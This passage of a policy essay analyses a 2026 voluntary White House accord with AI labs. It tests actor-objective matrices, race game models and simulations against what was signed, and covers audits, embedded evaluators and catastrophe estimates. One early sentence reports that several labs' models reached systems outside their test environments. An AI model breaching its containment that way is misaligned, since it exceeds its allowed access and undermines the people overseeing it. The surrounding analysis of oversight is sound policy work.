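The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reprints most of the text, including the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The Accord sets no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop their models.

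The clause on hacking responds to a series of embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported that their models had reached systems outside their test environments.

The outside audit falls well short of the testing Amodei asked for in June. The auditor assesses the company's controls rather than testing each model before release, and has no power to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same limit in most labs' existing arrangements, under which outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a lab. The Accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg had said much the same earlier in September when he rejected a coordinated slowdown.

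### Who stayed outside, and two readings

Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but Amazon did not sign. Neither did Microsoft or any developer from outside the United States. No legislature, foreign government, standards body or campaign group was a party to the accord.

That day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a stricter text, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The bill would create an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable standards and get access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if one posed an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department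 too much authority, and he wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. At the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles and promised no legislation.

The signatories read the Accord differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and told a reporter that the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people."

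The text gives some support to both Amodei's reading, in the sentence about future laws, and Sacks's, in the opening principle. Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example that favours Amodei, banking supervision, which began as an agreement among the supervised and later became binding by statute. But one successful transition is little evidence of how often voluntary schemes stay voluntary.

There was also a recent precedent: on 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework for frontier models (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Two months later, Democrats were still asking to see it (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

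### From October to early December

Trump had ruled out closer work with China before anyone signed the Accord. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes him on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot." He added that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the summit, Trump and Xi did agree to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global rules, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump could agree to a channel for talks and still refuse joint rules, so his position changed little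 over the autumn.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, put more pressure on the labs than the Accord did. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The investigation began in the summer, so the Accord did not cause it. But the FTC polices deceptive business practices, and a company that publicly promises an independent audit and then skips it might be open to a charge of deception. If so, the Accord could have a little legal force.

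Two of the labs embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Both companies had promised embedded evaluators before 29 September, so these appointments are weak evidence that the Accord changed anything.

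On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

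On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States belongs to the G20, and Trump had opposed global rules eleven days earlier.

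### What the matrix would have suggested

The worked matrix covers six actors and five objectives. Three of the actors, Anthropic, Meta and the White House, are parties to the Accord. The matrix's map of alliances is a poor guide to who would sign. It puts Anthropic and Meta in opposite camps, with no agreements and three disagreements, but both signed the Accord.

The influence scores are a better guide. The White House scores 3 for influence over each lab, and each lab scores 1 for influence over the White House. After the June export order, Anthropic in particular had a strong reason to accept an invitation.

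MACTOR has no rule for turning scores into the text of an agreement, so the predicted content depends on the method the analyst chooses. The analyst could, for example, include every objective with a positive weighted total among the three signatories, or only the objectives that none of them opposes.

| | Anthropic | Meta | White House | Weighted total of the three | Does anyone oppose it? | In the Accord? |
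|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Mandatory testing | +3 | −2 | −1 | −0.90 | Yes | No |
| O2 Slowdown tools | +3 | −2 | 0 | +0.98 | Yes | No |
| O3 Open weights | −1 | +3 | +2 | +4.92 | Yes | No |
| O4 Industry standards | +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | No | Yes, as regular meetings |
| O5 One US law | +1 | 0 | +3 | +6.39 | No | No |

The weighted totals get only two of the five items right. They correctly exclude mandatory testing and include industry standards, but they wrongly include slowdown tools, open weights and a single US law. The rule that nobody may object gets four right. It wrongly includes only the single law, and a voluntary pledge could not have cancelled state laws anyway. The result holds when OpenAI, Google and Nvidia are added, because none of them opposed industry standards.

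It makes sense that unanimity works better here, because each company could refuse to sign and a strong majority was not enough if the White House wanted all six. The weights describe a contest in which the powerful can override the rest, so the same matrix would need different rules for a voluntary pledge and for a vote in Congress.

The companies agreed to a voluntary outside audit of their own controls, which none of the five objectives describes. An analyst could have listed such an audit as an objective on 28 September, and few of the parties would have opposed it. But the calculation covers only the objectives that analysts list.

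### What race models would have suggested

In the race-or-pace game, each lab gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. Signing a text with no penalties does not change the payoffs, so both labs keep racing. An analyst using such a model on 28 September would have expected the Accord to have no effect on the labs' speed, and that prediction is probably right so far.

The game does not explain why companies would sign at all, which takes a second game about the decision to sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four layers cost a company $0.1 billion, and that refusing to sign adds five percentage points to the chance of a government order that would cost it $4 billion. Refusing then costs $0.2 billion on average, so the company signs. If the text also required the company to pace while its rivals raced, signing would cost it the $30 billion that racing adds in the earlier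 table. Even the certainty of a $4 billion order would not be enough to make it sign.

A race model reproduces the Accord's weak text and six signatures, but only because its payoffs were chosen to do so. It also gives the wrong reason for the Accord's lack of a limit on the pace of AI development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said they supported some form of pacing if others did the same. The resistance came from Meta, Nvidia and above all the White House. Race models usually treat the government as an enforcer or leave it out, so they can't represent a president who wants the race to continue. A matrix can, if the analyst scores the president correctly.

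Anthropic's delay in November seems to contradict the simplest model, in which no lab slows down alone. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for it, because a leader may wait while a rival catches up if both expect to pace afterwards. A more mundane explanation is that Anthropic gave up little, since a lab can hold back for a few days even in a fierce race. Five days after the announcement, it was too early to know whether any rival would respond.

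### Gan's model of the Accord

In November, Gan applied a race model to the Accord. The model covers a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and customers. It chooses the share for research on stronger models and keeps it for the whole period, while Gan fixes the safety share at 5 per cent.

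Computing power doubles every six months whatever a lab does, so a lab that slows down has more of it at each later stage. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22.

The danger at any moment is:

hazard = (danger of having the model + danger of advancing it × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means longer exposure to each dangerous model. In Gan's baseline, the benefit outweighs the added risk. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

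A lab's payoff multiplies the chance that everyone survives by the discounted value of the company:

payoff = chance of survival × e^(−rT) × (Π × p + B)

Here T is the lab's arrival date, r is the monthly discount rate, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p is the lab's chance of winning that prize, and B is what the lab is worth whether or not it wins. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

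A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by enough. The hurdle is much higher for racing labs than for an industry that moves together:

- racing lab: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π
- common rule for all labs: r

N is the number of labs and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent a month and π at one half, the racing hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The first term is 0.75 because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The 7.5 comes from the prize, which a lab with a head start takes from another lab.

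| Three labs | Share of compute for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, if speed did not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent and 18-month figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan calls them illustrative and also runs a case in which a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 per cent to 3.8 per cent.

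#### What the Accord changes in the model

The Accord leaves every lab free to choose its research share and does not raise the racing hurdle. In Gan's model the labs therefore keep putting 50 per cent of their computing power into research. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change that share.

The audits could still help by making labs work harder on safety. Gan estimates the largest effect this could have by assuming a higher safety share for every lab.

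| Safety share | Research share, racing labs | Catastrophe, racing labs | Catastrophe, common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Labs respond to better safety by racing faster. If audits made safety research more productive instead, this faster racing would cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the gain. Even so, a fall from 75 to 54 per cent would be a very large improvement if anything like it happened. But the Accord does not require any company to spend five times as much on safety.

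A pledge by one lab does less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the coordinated share, the others slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound everyone. A voluntary promise by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan's contest formula also gives a rough estimate of how much Anthropic's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. Among three otherwise equal labs, a six-week delay lowers a lab's chance from 33.3 to about 31.1 per cent, and a three-day delay lowers it to 33.2 per cent. A delay as small as the AI Futures Project estimated would therefore barely lower the chance, which fits with a company choosing to delay while the race continues.

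#### How far to trust it

The conclusion that the Accord will not slow the race follows almost directly from how Gan sets up the model. In the model, speed depends on the hurdle, and an audit cannot change any term in the hurdle. The model is more useful for showing what would have to be true for the Accord to matter than for forecasting.

The Accord might matter by giving labs information about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, embedded evaluators help by revealing rivals' hidden progress. In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and never revise it, so they cannot react to anything an evaluator reveals. The two models disagree about evaluators because of this assumption. The Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so labs would learn little about their rivals unless the evaluators' own reports provided that information.

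Gan's results are also sensitive to the length of the takeoff and the number of labs. Gan chooses κ so that labs race at a 50 per cent research share, but no value of κ achieves this if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The AI Futures forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. With κ left at 0.075 and a takeoff of 12 months or less, labs race at the maximum share of 95 per cent. Five of the six signatories develop frontier models, and with five labs Gan's model also reaches the maximum share, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe.

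Gan finds that AI labs could slow down without a common rule if every lab published its research findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its work adds, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. In the matrix, open weights belong to Meta's camp and slowdown tools to Anthropic's opposing camp. Gan's result suggests that openness could serve both camps, but only under ideal conditions. In practice, companies release weights late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

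### What a simulation would have needed

None of the simulations described earlier could have represented the lunch of 29 September. The firms in them choose how safely to develop AI, or whether to buy insurance. A simulation of the Accord would need a host who decides whom to invite and what to propose, and companies that can sign, refuse or ask for changes. It would also need some consequence for refusing a president.

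A model would also need a rule for when each company signs. One plausible rule is that a company signs once enough others have. If the six companies need 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others respectively, the first signs, the second follows, and eventually all six sign. If the second company needs 2 others instead of 1, only the first signs. A modeller would have to know these thresholds almost exactly, and the companies may not know them themselves.

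A modeller could derive a rule from Meta's past behaviour, but the precedents conflict. Meta had refused to sign the European Commission's code of practice, and a simulated Meta that repeated that answer would also have turned down the White House. The August meeting at the White House suggests the opposite. To predict Meta correctly, the modeller would need a rule that treats the two governments differently, and the only evidence for such a rule was that one meeting.

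A much simpler forecast, based on that August meeting, is that the same companies would agree to another voluntary text. Without scores, payoffs or code, it would have correctly named five of the six signatories and predicted that the text would be weak. Any method credited with predicting the Accord ought to do better than this.

A role-play exercise might have added more. Teams playing the six companies and the White House could have drafted their own page on 28 September, and might have come up with the outside audit that the list of objectives lacked.

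### A test made in hindsight

Nobody ran any of these analyses before 29 September. Someone who already knew what the Accord contained wrote down both the scores dated 28 September and the rule that nobody may object. That rule was chosen over the weighted totals after it turned out to fit the Accord better. The payoffs in the signing game were picked to match the result, and Gan wrote in November. The analyses show that some of the methods can accommodate the Accord, but not that any of them would have predicted it.

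One mistake in the matrix suggests that not everything was corrected in hindsight. The matrix gives the White House a 0 on slowdown tools, although Trump had said two days earlier that the country would not be putting on brakes. This error affected the result.

### Rescoring the matrix

Three position scores need to change by early December:

- The White House on slowdown tools goes from 0 to −2, because of Trump's refusal in September and his opposition to global rules in November.
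- The White House on industry standards goes from 0 to +2, because it sponsored an agreement under which companies meet to set their own.
- Meta on industry standards goes from 0 to +1, because it signed that agreement.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown tools, sum of scores | +4 | +2 |
| Slowdown tools, weighted total | +3.35 | −0.40 |
| Industry standards, sum of scores | +6 | +9 |
| Industry standards, weighted total | +5.21 | +9.61 |
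| Agreements between pairs of actors | 13 | 21 |
| Disagreements between pairs of actors | 16 | 18 |

The weighted balance on slowdown tools moves from in favour to narrowly against, although the unweighted sum is still positive. A White House score of −1 would have left the weighted total at +1.47, so the reversal depends on how strongly the analyst thinks Trump opposes the idea. Basu describes American dominance in AI as increasingly central to the legacy Trump wants, which would justify a score of −2 or even −3.

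The camps are less distinct than before, with five pairs of actors now agreeing on some objectives and disagreeing on others, up from two in the original map. Anthropic and Meta agree for the first time, on industry standards. Weighted agreement between Anthropic and the White House rises from 3.2 to 5.4, but disagreement rises more, from 4.3 to 7.3, because they now clash over pacing as well. This is consistent with the conduct of Anthropic's chief executive, who signed the president's Accord and called it a start, then two months later delayed a training run that the president presumably wanted to go ahead.

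The influence scores do not change, partly because of a defect in the scale. The FTC's demands give the American government another source of leverage over Anthropic, but the government's score was already 3, and a 4 would mean it dominates the company. The other changes concern parties that have no row. Evaluators such as METR now work inside two labs and can publish what they find, and Britain has an international agreement to promote. Adding a row for either would change every power coefficient, as splitting the White House did.

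### The three approaches side by side

| | Actor-objective analysis | Race models | Agent-based simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scores for positions and influence, mostly from public statements and past disputes | Payoffs, the chance of catastrophe, and what each lab can see of its rivals | Decision rules for every party, a starting point and an order of events |
| Outputs | Likely allies and opponents, power coefficients, weighted totals | Equilibria, and the fines or conditions that would change them | A range of possible histories with rough frequencies |
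| Right about the Accord | The White House's hold over the labs; four of five objectives, if nobody may object | No limit on speed without a way to enforce it; little reason to expect a slower race | Nothing, since no simulation of the event existed |
| Missed | Anthropic and Meta signing together; the voluntary audit; Trump's opposition to a slowdown, through a scoring error | A government that wants the race to go on; in the simplest version, a lab that delays on its own | Meta's signature, if companies repeat their answer to the European code |
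| Could not address | When the parties would meet, and whether they would keep their promises | Who would receive an invitation, and why a company would sign a text with no effect on its payoffs | Almost everything, until someone has evidence for how companies decide to sign |
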